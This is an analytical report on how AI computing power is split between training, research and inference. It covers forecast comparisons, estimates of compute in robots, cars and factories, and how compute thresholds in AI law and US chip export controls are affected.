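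Forecasts still disagree about whether frontier developers will keep most of their compute for research. Gartner expects organisations to move from developing models to running them, whereas AI 2027 forecasts that the leading developer will shift compute towards research because AI makes research more productive. The share of compute that Anthropic uses to serve its models has fallen, which fits AI 2027 so far, although a shortage of chips also held that share down.

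The other is how much of the world's compute frontier developers will control. AI 2027 expects the AI laboratories of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta to use 54% of it by the end of 2027, not counting Anthropic. If frontier developers had 60% in total and each used only 13% of its compute to serve customers, while everyone else still used 83% of their chips for inference, inference's share worldwide would be 41%. That is well below the 67% that the same formula gave for Deloitte's 2026 forecast. McKinsey's and Futurum's forecasts for 2030 could therefore be right about ordinary customers but too high for the world.

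The forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI's need for power will grow. McKinsey's figures imply growth of 1.3-fold a year until 2030, Epoch AI expects 1.6-fold, and AI 2027's estimates grow 1.9-fold a year between 2024 and 2027. Some of the difference comes from McKinsey's high starting point. Its figure for 2025 is almost three times AI 2027's, but its growth rate would give 73 gigawatts in 2027, not far from AI 2027's 62.

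### Forecasts that have come due

Several of these forecasts covered 2025, or years that are far enough along to judge.

| Forecast | Value forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
| Power for AI data centres, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | 15 GW | At least 21 GW, if the chips resembled OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's average fleet in 2025 (AI 2027) | 1 million H100e | About 0.9 million |
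| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 (AI 2027) | $14 billion | $13.1 billion |
| OpenAI's compute costs in 2025 (AI 2027) | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| OpenAI's serving share in 2025 (AI 2027) | 30% | 36–58% |
| AI data-centre spending in 2026 (Deloitte) | $400–450 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Spending on rented AI chips in 2026 (Gartner) | $37.5 billion | $42.3 billion (August forecast) |

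AI 2027 accurately forecast the size of OpenAI's fleet and its revenue. Its figure for the world stock was also close, but partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. It started from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about 6.7 million, and it expected the stock to double in 2025, but the stock tripled. It gave two figures for compute costs in different parts of the forecast, and the higher one was almost exactly right.

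AI 2027 was less accurate on the split than on the totals. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's compute in 2025 as divided roughly evenly between research and inference, so AI 2027's 30% for customers was too low. Its 40% for training runs in 2024 was probably too high. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, and although AI 2027 also counts runs for unreleased models, those are unlikely to account for the whole difference. AI 2027 allowed only 4% for experiments. This pattern makes sense because forecasters could check the totals against chip orders and press reports on spending, but had almost no evidence on how OpenAI used its chips.

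Forecasts of total spending have tended to be too low. Deloitte cited a prediction by Nvidia's chief executive that annual data-centre spending would reach $1 trillion in 2028, and Epoch AI now expects AI capital spending to approach that rate in 2026. The two totals may not cover the same things, but a chip seller's optimism does not seem to have inflated this forecast. Epoch AI's projection for the hyperscalers has held up better. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, as Epoch AI had projected.

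The market-wide shares are much harder to check because the forecasters publish no measurements of use to compare them with. Gartner raised its forecast for rented AI chips in 2026 by 13% between October and August, yet inference's share stayed at 55%. Either new data confirmed the share or Gartner applied the old percentage to a larger total. The estimates differ even for 2025, when inference made up 50% of spending according to Gartner's October figures and 58.6% according to Futurum.

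## How much computing power will robots, vehicles and factories need?

None of these forecasts gives a separate figure for machines that act in the physical world. Robots, vehicles and factories add to demand for computing power in three ways. Companies use data centres to develop the models that control robots and cars, the machines carry chips that run the finished models, and manufacturers use AI in their plants, for example to simulate a production line or inspect products. The available figures suggest that these uses together take a few percent of the world's AI compute. Much of that capacity is in parked cars, so data centres probably do most of the actual computing.

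### Training compute for robot models

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models tested on real manipulation tasks, in which a robot grasps and moves objects. It fitted a trend to the 14 models that were among the five largest of their time. In August 2025 the trend stood at about 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1% of the trend for frontier models. It had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, almost as fast as the frontier trend, so the gap was not closing.

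The 1% may even be too high. Two of the largest data points, both from 2022, are PaLM, a Google language model that planned a robot's actions without any further training. The largest robot model of 2025 in the data was a version of Nvidia's video-generating model Cosmos that researchers had fine-tuned to control a robot arm. It took 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, or 0.3% of Grok 4's total.

Most of this small amount of compute has little to do with robots. Epoch AI counts all the compute used to train any weights that affect what the robot does, including the training of any language or image model that the developers started from. The largest training effort on robot data alone, for Nvidia's humanoid robot model GR00T N1.5, used about 10²³ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, that takes 80,000 H100-hours, or a little over three days on 1,000 chips, and costs about $160,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

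However, the estimates leave out simulation and the generation of training data, which may take more compute than the training itself. Nvidia used its Cosmos models to generate training data for GR00T N1, and training the largest Cosmos model took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, 21 times the total for GR00T N1. Only part of that compute should count toward GR00T N1, because Nvidia can use Cosmos for many other models.

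Epoch AI also had to leave out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30. It looked for larger training runs in July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of any, but that search is more than a year old. The data cover only manipulation. No similar comparison is possible for vehicles because Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, do not publish the training compute of their driving models.

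### Is data scarcer than computing power?

Epoch AI argues that robot developers use little compute because they can't yet use more of it effectively. Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that have enough chips to train much larger models for other purposes. In 2023, for example, Google DeepMind used about 88 times as much compute for its language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra as for its robot model RT-2. Epoch AI concluded from public comments and private correspondence with robotics experts that a shortage of robot data was a key constraint, and suggests that limited hardware may also contribute.

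Language models learned from text that people had already written, but developers of robot models have to record most of their data. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while it records its movements, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's work. Fang, who built RH20T, a dataset of robots touching and handling objects, said in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that robotics was at "the very initial stage" compared with language processing.

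Robot developers also gain little from the latest language models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes the link between language models and robotics as weak. Robots use a vision-language model to understand a command and recognise the objects on a table, and fairly small models already do this well. Better language skills don't necessarily help a robot plan its movements. The essay's newsletter edition, on ameliakmichael, reports that Physical Intelligence used a model with 3 billion weights for its robot model π0, and the American humanoid maker Figure used one with 7 billion for its model Helix.

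Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, combined results from 198 papers and found that robot models improve with more compute, data and weights, much as other models do. More recently, the investment firm Activant Capital described results from Generalist AI's tests of its own models. The company trained its model GEN-0 on over 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, about ten times as much as any earlier robot dataset, and performance jumped once models passed 7 billion weights. The next version, GEN-1, succeeded 99% of the time on average across several dexterous tasks, up from 64%.

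General models are also replacing specialised ones. According to Epoch AI, the Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with models trained for a single task, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did at least as well on nearly every task. This gives developers a reason to train one large model instead of many small ones.

The supply of data may be growing quickly too. Figure said in September 2026 that its data-collection project, Index, was recording 35 minutes of data every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day, enough to pass GEN-0's total in less than a week.

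But recording so much data does not by itself create an enormous demand for chips. Suppose that a model reads five frames of video a second, at 256 tokens a frame. A day of Index then contains about 230 billion tokens, and a year about 85 trillion. For a model with 7 billion weights, at 6 FLOP per weight per token, one pass over the year's data takes:

85 trillion × 7 billion × 6 ≈ 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP

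This would cost about $6 million at the utilisation and price used above. A model 100 times larger would cost about $570 million, but it would be too big to run on a robot, so Figure would have to train a smaller model to imitate it.

Simulation and generated video could raise demand much further, because they let developers use compute to produce data. A developer that is short of real recordings can run thousands of virtual robots at once or generate new scenes with a video model.

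### Figure's and Tesla's clusters

Figure's spending plans are the strongest sign that a robot company expects to need much more compute. In September 2026 it announced a deal with the cloud company Nscale for up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Barstow, Texas. The initial commitment is $3.5 billion, and the companies intend to increase it to over $6 billion. Figure says it is now "largely bound by data and compute".

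At August 2025 prices for long contracts, a GB200 costs about $29,000 a year to rent, so $3.5 billion would pay for about 30,000 of them for four years. Rubin chips are more powerful and probably cost more, so the initial $3.5 billion can't pay for 100,000 of them for very long, and the 100,000 figure is better read as an option. Still, 30,000 GB200s have about as much computing power as 77,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, they could repeat GR00T N1.5's robot-specific training in about an hour.

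The deal is weaker evidence of need than its size suggests. Nscale will not install the first chips until the second half of 2027. Gonzales (2026) calculated in *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push* that the commitment is nearly twice the total Figure has raised, so Figure will have to find most of the money later. According to The Next Web's *Nscale is selling Figure $3.5bn of compute and buying a stake*, Nscale has also invested in Figure, and Nvidia has invested in both, so the sellers are helping to finance the buyer.

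Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists two clusters in Texas as in production, Cortex 1 with over 90 megawatts of capacity and Cortex 2 with over 115. Converge Digest reported Tesla's own figures for early 2026 as more than 100,000 H100e at Cortex 1 and more than 130,000 at Cortex 2. These figures imply about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, close to the GB200's 1,210, so they are consistent if Tesla uses mostly Blackwell chips. Tesla warns that installed capacity is not the same as current output.

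Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost* reports that Tesla had 81,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2025. By mid-2026 it had 230,000, so its capacity almost tripled in about nine months, faster than the world's stock grew. If the world's running stock grew 2.6-fold a year from 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, Tesla had about 0.9% of it by mid-2026. Tesla's capacity was then a little over a tenth of what OpenAI had six months earlier.

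Tesla says Cortex 2 supports both cars and humanoid robots but doesn't divide the compute between them. Driving probably takes most of it, because Tesla sells driving software to more than a million customers and had no production line for its humanoid, Optimus, until the third quarter of 2026. Tesla more than doubled its computing power in six months even though it has millions of cars that can record driving data, which suggests that data isn't the only limit. A company with enough data still seems to want a lot of compute, though so far much less than a frontier developer.

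### Why control stays on the machine

A robot or car has to act within a fixed time, and a connection to a data centre adds a delay that the maker can't control. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) puts the delay for a chat query at 100–800 milliseconds through the cloud and 20–100 milliseconds on a nearby computer. The paper argues for local computing, and its figures are not for robots, but they give an idea of the scale. A car on a motorway, moving at about 30 metres a second, would travel 3 to 24 metres during the cloud delay and 0.6 to 3 metres during the local one.

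Balance requires an even faster response. A walking robot that corrects its joints 200 times a second has five milliseconds for each correction, so small models or conventional control software must do this on board. Safety also requires on-board computing, because a car's brakes have to work even if a data centre fails or the car loses its signal in a tunnel.

Slower decisions can still use a data centre. A robot might ask a large model every ten seconds what to do next while its own computer handles the movement. If each request used 1,000 tokens on a model like Kimi K2.6, a million robots would need:

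1 million × 100 tokens per second × 64 billion FLOP ÷ (1.979×10¹⁵ × 20%) ≈ 16,000 H100e

That is tiny by chatbot standards. Each robot would have to send much longer or far more frequent requests before it used about as much computing power in the cloud as it carries on board.

The on-board computer also limits the size of the model a robot can run. A trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, far more than a robot's computer can hold. A 7-billion-weight model like Helix's fits easily. If it processes 500 tokens eight times a second, it needs 56 trillion FLOP per second.

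Older machines need even smaller models. Tesla's cars have had several generations of computer, and its latest driving software runs on the newer AI4. For cars with the older AI3, Tesla used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Such companies make up for the limits of on-board chips partly with extra training in data centres, since each generation of hardware on the road may need its own version of the model.

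### How much computing power the machines carry

Nvidia advertises a peak of about 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Jetson Thor, a computer it sells for humanoid robots. Since 8-bit arithmetic runs at roughly half the speed, this converts to:

2,070 ÷ 2 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.52 H100e

A million robots with Jetson Thor computers would carry about 520,000 H100e, or 3% of the stock running worldwide at the end of 2025. That figure is based on peak arithmetic speed, which overstates what the robots could do with large models. Jetson Thor reads its memory at about 273 gigabytes a second, about a twelfth of the H100's 3,350.

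The amount of computing robots do also depends on how many hours they work. A robot that works 20 hours a day uses its chips 83% of the time, so a million of them do the work of about 430,000 H100e running constantly. If they work one eight-hour shift a day, that falls to 170,000. A data centre can give idle chips other work, but the chips in a parked robot usually do nothing. A forecast of chip sales should therefore count every robot, while a comparison of work done should also account for hours of use.

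Far fewer than a million humanoids exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. At that rate, production since 2022 adds up to little more than 21,000. If every one of them had a Jetson Thor, which most do not, their combined computing power would be about 11,000 H100e.

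The next table combines their production estimates with assumed computing power for each machine: 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second for a humanoid, 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a four-legged robot or an industrial arm, and 5 trillion for a drone or a robot vacuum cleaner.

| Machine | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double | Assumed H100e per machine | H100e added in 2025 |
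|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 0.52 | 8,000 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 0.05 | 4,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 0.05 | 29,000 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 0.0025 | 83,000 |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 0.0025 | 40,000 |

The total is about 165,000 H100e, or 1.2% of the roughly 13 million that chip designers added to the world stock that year. This is probably too high, because many arms repeat a programmed movement and many drones have no AI chip. Humanoids get most of the attention but account for only 5% of the total. If these assumptions are roughly right, cheap vacuum cleaners together have more computing power than humanoids.

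Cars account for much more computing power. Tesla had delivered 9.7 million vehicles by June 2026. Its AI3 computer, introduced in 2019, performs 144 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.07 H100e. If every car had one, the fleet would carry about 700,000 H100e, three times the capacity of Tesla's Cortex clusters. The oldest cars have slower computers and some cars are no longer on the road, but the newer AI4 computer is faster than AI3, so the real figure may well be higher. Epoch AI does not count Tesla's chips, so they are additional to its estimate of the world stock.

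Cars spend most of their time parked, though, and few drivers use the software. ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l'utile crolla del 43%* reports that 1.74 million customers were paying for Tesla's driver-assistance system in the third quarter of 2026. If each drove for an hour a day with an AI3 computer, their cars would provide as much computing as about 5,000 H100e running constantly, or 2% of Cortex. With computers five times as fast, the share would still be only about 11%.

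Robotaxis run for longer hours, but there are still few of them. ABC Color's *Tesla reduce un 19,5 % su beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026) reports that Tesla's service had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is about 133,000 hours of driving. If each car carried half an H100e, that driving would have used as much capacity as the Cortex clusters supply in 17 minutes. Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis in late 2025, and a fleet ten times that size with one H100e per car would carry only 25,000 H100e.

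Neither company regularly publishes its fleet size together with the capacity of its computers. Other carmakers, especially in China, also sell vehicles with powerful driving computers, and nobody has added up their capacity. The total for all vehicles could be several times Tesla's, and its absence is the largest gap in the on-board figures.

### Factories

Computing needs vary widely among industrial AI tasks. Plant simulation, in which engineers test changes on a virtual copy of a factory before making them, takes large computing clusters. In inspection, a small model checks camera images for defects, usually on a computer next to the production line. In process control, software adjusts settings such as temperature or pressure as sensor readings change.

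Inspection cameras and process controllers in factories need little computing power. A camera that takes ten pictures a second and uses 100 billion FLOP to process each one would need a trillion FLOP per second. That is 0.0025 H100e at 20% utilisation, so a million such cameras would need about 2,500 H100e. A process controller with a million weights that updates 100 times a second needs 200 million FLOP per second, so ten million of them would need roughly one H100 at full speed. Companies usually install much larger computers than this, because each computer has to handle its own task and can't share capacity with others.

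Large industrial clusters therefore exist mainly for simulation and training models. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that Samsung and Hyundai would each build a cluster with about 50,000 of its chips. It had earlier announced an industrial cloud in Germany, with Deutsche Telekom, that would have about 10,000. If all 110,000 chips were as powerful as a GB200, they would supply 278,000 H100e, which is 1.7% of the stock running at the end of 2025 and almost exactly the amount Anthropic rented from SpaceX in a single deal.

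These are planned sizes and don't show how many chips are running. In Figure's deal with Nscale, for example, the gap between the announcement and the first chips is about a year. The clusters' purposes also overlap. Samsung designs chips and phones, and Hyundai develops self-driving cars and owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, so assigning both clusters to factories would count some vehicle and robot development as industrial.

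H100e is also a poor unit for measuring simulation, because physics calculations often need 64-bit precision and rendering realistic scenes uses parts of the chip that do no AI arithmetic. A cluster that spent half its time on such work would have the same number of H100e as an identical cluster that only trained models.

No public source measures how much compute manufacturers use for each of these tasks. Manufacturers' accounts combine it with other computing costs, and many manufacturers rent capacity from cloud companies, which don't report their customers' industries in enough detail. The unexplained 8.3 million H100e outside the frontier laboratories at the end of 2025 must include some industrial use, but there is no good basis for estimating what share.

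### How the forecasts work

Forecasts of on-board compute multiply three numbers for each kind of machine:

H100e added in a year = machines made × share with an AI computer × H100e per machine

A forecaster can estimate how many machines are in service by adding up several years of production and subtracting the machines that have worn out. Denain and Rivière estimate production for 2030. They imagine that robots become very useful at the end of 2027 and ask how fast manufacturers could respond. Factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries. Among components, the tightest limit is the supply of high-precision reducers, gears that lower a motor's speed to increase the force at a joint. If humanoid makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year.

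Denain and Rivière think that, after such a surge in demand, output of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The table below adds a case without the surge, in which output stays at the 200,000 a year they project for 2027. Each robot has either today's 0.52 H100e or 2.3 H100e, which is what the same money would buy by 2030 if chips' performance per dollar kept improving 1.35-fold a year.

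| Humanoids made per year, end of 2030 | At 0.52 H100e each | At 2.3 H100e each |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (no surge in demand) | 0.1 million | 0.5 million |
| 1.5 million | 0.8 million | 3.5 million |
| 5 million | 2.6 million | 12 million |
| 15 million | 7.8 million | 35 million |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of robots, which varies 75-fold from the top row to the bottom, while compute per robot varies 4.5-fold. Total demand therefore depends more on whether humanoids become useful enough to buy than on their chips. Denain and Rivière note that most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing, so recent growth is weak evidence of demand for robots that do paid work. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million by 2031, a projection they consider much more speculative than their others.

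Even the bottom row of the table is small compared with the expected supply of chips. Companies would add about 690 million H100e in 2030 at Epoch AI's growth rate for installed capacity, or about 290 million at AI 2027's slower rate. The highest figure in the table would be 5–12% of those additions, and the figure for 5 million robots would be at most 4%. Most on-board chips also use ordinary low-power memory, so they don't compete for the high-bandwidth memory that has limited data-centre chips. They do compete for production lines, and Quartz reports that TSMC and Samsung will both make Tesla's next chip, AI5.

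Longer-range forecasts are larger. Morgan Stanley estimates that over a billion humanoid robots could exist by 2050, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. At today's 0.52 H100e each, a billion of them would carry 520 million H100e. That is 26 times the world stock at the end of 2025, but less than half of the 1.2 billion H100e the stock would reach by the end of 2030 if it grew at Epoch AI's rate.

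Robot production could reach such numbers if prices fall. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that a humanoid costs about $100,000 today, that perhaps 10,000 are made a year, and that each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%. The cost would then fall to $20,000 after about seven doublings, when output would be roughly 1.5 million robots a year. Todd notes that the reduction per doubling has ranged from 5% to 40% in other industries. Reaching $20,000 would take about 31 doublings at 5% but only about three at 40%, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate.

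Multiplying the number of machines by the compute in each one leaves out development in data centres, which today uses more computing power than the robots themselves. Forecasts of development compute have to start with budgets, as they do for language models. A large robot training run now needs about 1% as much compute as a frontier run. Epoch AI estimated that one frontier run occupies about 2.5% of the world's capacity while it lasts, so a robot run takes about 0.025%. If robot developers solved the data problem and closed the gap, one robot run would take 2.5%, even if no more robots were sold. Epoch AI calls this gap a compute overhang and warns that it could lead to rapid gains in what robots can do.

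Companies' own production targets have been a poor basis for these forecasts. IEEE Spectrum reports that Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first production line, and it intended to use the first robots to collect training data. Musk now expects to deliver Optimus robots to outside companies towards the end of 2027, according to ClubAlfa. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Figure and Agility Robotics, two of the best-funded American makers, each shipped about 150 humanoids in one year, a number it took from the prospectus of Unitree, a Chinese competitor.

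Outside analysts predicted the total more accurately. Bank of America forecast shipments of 18,000 humanoids in 2025, and Denain and Rivière later estimated production at 16,000. But the bank made its forecast within a year of the result, when orders were already visible. Tesla now aims for capacity of 1 million a year for its current design, Optimus 3, and 10 million for the next, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The world's present supply of reducers could support a twentieth of the larger target.

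## What does the division mean for rules based on computing power?

Governments regulate computing power because outsiders can observe it more easily than anything else in AI development. Anyone can copy software or data in minutes, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, a building to house them and a large supply of electricity. One company, TSMC, makes most of the chips, so a government with influence over the supply chain can restrict who gets them. Computing power is also a quantity, so lawmakers can write a limit into a statute and developers can work out in advance whether a planned run will exceed it.

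These advantages are greatest for a single large training run. Compute used in experiments, in answering customers' requests or in the chips inside machines is much harder to observe. Rules designed for large training runs therefore become less effective as developers move compute to other uses.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a law presumes that a model warrants extra obligations for its developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

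California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, SB 315. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $220 million, on the assumptions that earlier gave $22 million for a run of 10²⁵.

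Two federal thresholds of 10²⁶ operations no longer apply. An executive order required developers to report training runs above that size to the government from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). An export rule from the same month would have required a licence to send the weights of models trained above the threshold abroad, if the developer kept those weights private (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). The government never enforced the rule.

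| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar work before release | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Training, broadly as in California | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
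| US executive order | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training runs | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights | 10²⁶ operations | Training of models with private weights | Issued in January 2025, withdrawn in November 2026 |

Both the EU and California count compute beyond pretraining, but neither law mentions the experiments that precede a run. Since final runs take only a minority of research compute, a model can stay under a threshold even if its developer used far more compute in total. In the earlier example, experiments took 90% of the money and used chips half as efficiently as the final run, so a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require another 4.5×10²⁶ FLOP for experiments.

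Counting synthetic data adds little to the EU's total. If a model like Kimi K2.6 wrote 10 trillion tokens of training data, generating them would take about 6.4×10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the threshold. Training the model that wrote the data could have taken hundreds of times more compute, which the Act does not mention.

Companies that modify somebody else's model can usually use even more compute before they take on a developer's duties. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, they normally take on those duties only if their changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, a third would be about 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP.

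### Do thresholds still identify the most capable models?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that a rapid shift to inference could "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. The effect depends on where developers use the extra inference. If they use it after release, to give the model longer to reason, a model below the threshold can become much more capable without crossing it. If they use it during training, the effects are harder to predict, and range from a revival of pretraining to models that repeatedly help to train better successors.

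A developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model more capable while raising its FLOP count only slightly, even though California's law counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning. If a developer pretrained a model with 9×10²⁵ FLOP and then increased reinforcement learning ten-fold, as in Ord's example of o1 and o3, the total would rise from 9.1×10²⁵ to 9.9×10²⁵ FLOP and stay below California's threshold.

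Longer reasoning can make up for a larger gap in training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, writing about 14 times as many tokens made up for a ten-fold difference, the same as the difference between the EU's threshold and California's.

OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which also weakens the link between training compute and capability. If GPT-4.5 took about 2×10²⁶ FLOP to train, GPT-5 could have been above or below California's threshold. By Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4.5, both models were below it.

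*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as the best current tool for identifying models that may be risky and need further scrutiny, but does not claim that they are enough on their own. A developer can easily calculate training compute before the model exists, whereas tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model and expert staff. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to test, so Heim and Koessler consider it misguided to ask whether compute or capability makes the better threshold.

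This defence holds up well for the largest developers. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GB200s for six months, the run used about 140 times the EU's threshold. A developer couldn't replace nearly that much training with a 14-fold increase in reasoning. Thresholds are more likely to miss smaller models, especially open-weight ones that anybody can fine-tune and then run for as long as they can afford. Whether that is a serious failure depends on how dangerous such models become.

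Better methods make fixed thresholds less useful even if models don't reason for longer. If methods improve three-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, 10²⁵ FLOP now produces a model about as good as 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP would have three years ago. Heim and Koessler suggest studying "effective compute", which adjusts for such improvements, and combining training compute with test results or the number of users. But regulators would have to estimate how good each developer's methods are, which developers keep secret.

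California's revenue test does not close the gap, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the compute limits. The test exempts small companies from those duties. If exceeding either limit were enough, they would also apply to a large company whose models reason for a long time but took little compute to train.

Simply adding inference to the total wouldn't work. In the earlier example, a chatbot with a billion users would need about 3.3×10¹⁹ FLOP per second and would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three and a half days. Every popular chatbot would pass the EU's threshold within a week or two of its release, however weak the model.

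A limit on the compute used for each task would be closer to Ord's concern, but a single task uses very little. A 100-step agent task on a model like Kimi K2.6 processes about 208,000 new tokens if the provider caches the rest. That takes about 1.3×10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a billionth of the EU's threshold. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need to know how much compute each task used, which only the company running the model can measure.

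The debate has not produced an agreed replacement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and that nobody has yet published a comprehensive framework for governing inference. In the revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord softens part of his case, expecting more inference after release to make open-weight models only "somewhat" less important.

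### Export controls and chips for inference

The effect of chip export controls on training and inference depends on which features of a chip they restrict. American rules use total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. TPP measures the arithmetic speed that matters most for training and for reading long inputs, but not the memory speed that matters more when a model writes its answer.

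Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its rules on arithmetic speed in 2023. The table compares it with other chips, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Arithmetic, H100 = 1 | Memory speed, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
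| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Limit in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6,500 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| GB200 | about 40,000 | 8,000 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The H20 was weak for training but strong for serving, because it has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. Matching one H100 in training would take seven H20s, and probably more in practice, because more chips have to exchange more data. When memory is the limit, though, one H20 could generate tokens about 20% faster than an H100.

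In April 2025 the American government began to require a licence for the H20 and any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, which effectively stopped sales. That summer it agreed to allow them again. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the H200 as fully capable of training modern foundation models, so the policy no longer steered Chinese buyers towards chips that were good mainly for inference.

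The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Since 15 January it has decided case by case for chips below both limits in the table. An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and its shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of its shipments to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. The buyer must also control who uses the chips over the cloud, for both training and inference.

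Few of these chips have reached mainland China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then said on 17 November, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them. China has restricted imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. These would equal about 600,000 H100s for training but about 860,000 for work limited by memory speed.

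### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

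On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit covers one data centre or several linked ones that share work. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. It takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which National Law Review expected on 19 November.

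*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. At 35% utilisation, that many H100s would need about 440 days to do 10²⁵ FLOP and 12 years to do 10²⁶. The same chips could run a chatbot for about 9 million people under the assumptions used earlier for Google's Gemini app. The rule does not refer to this difference between training and running a model, but its limit stops a company from training a frontier model while leaving room for a modest service.

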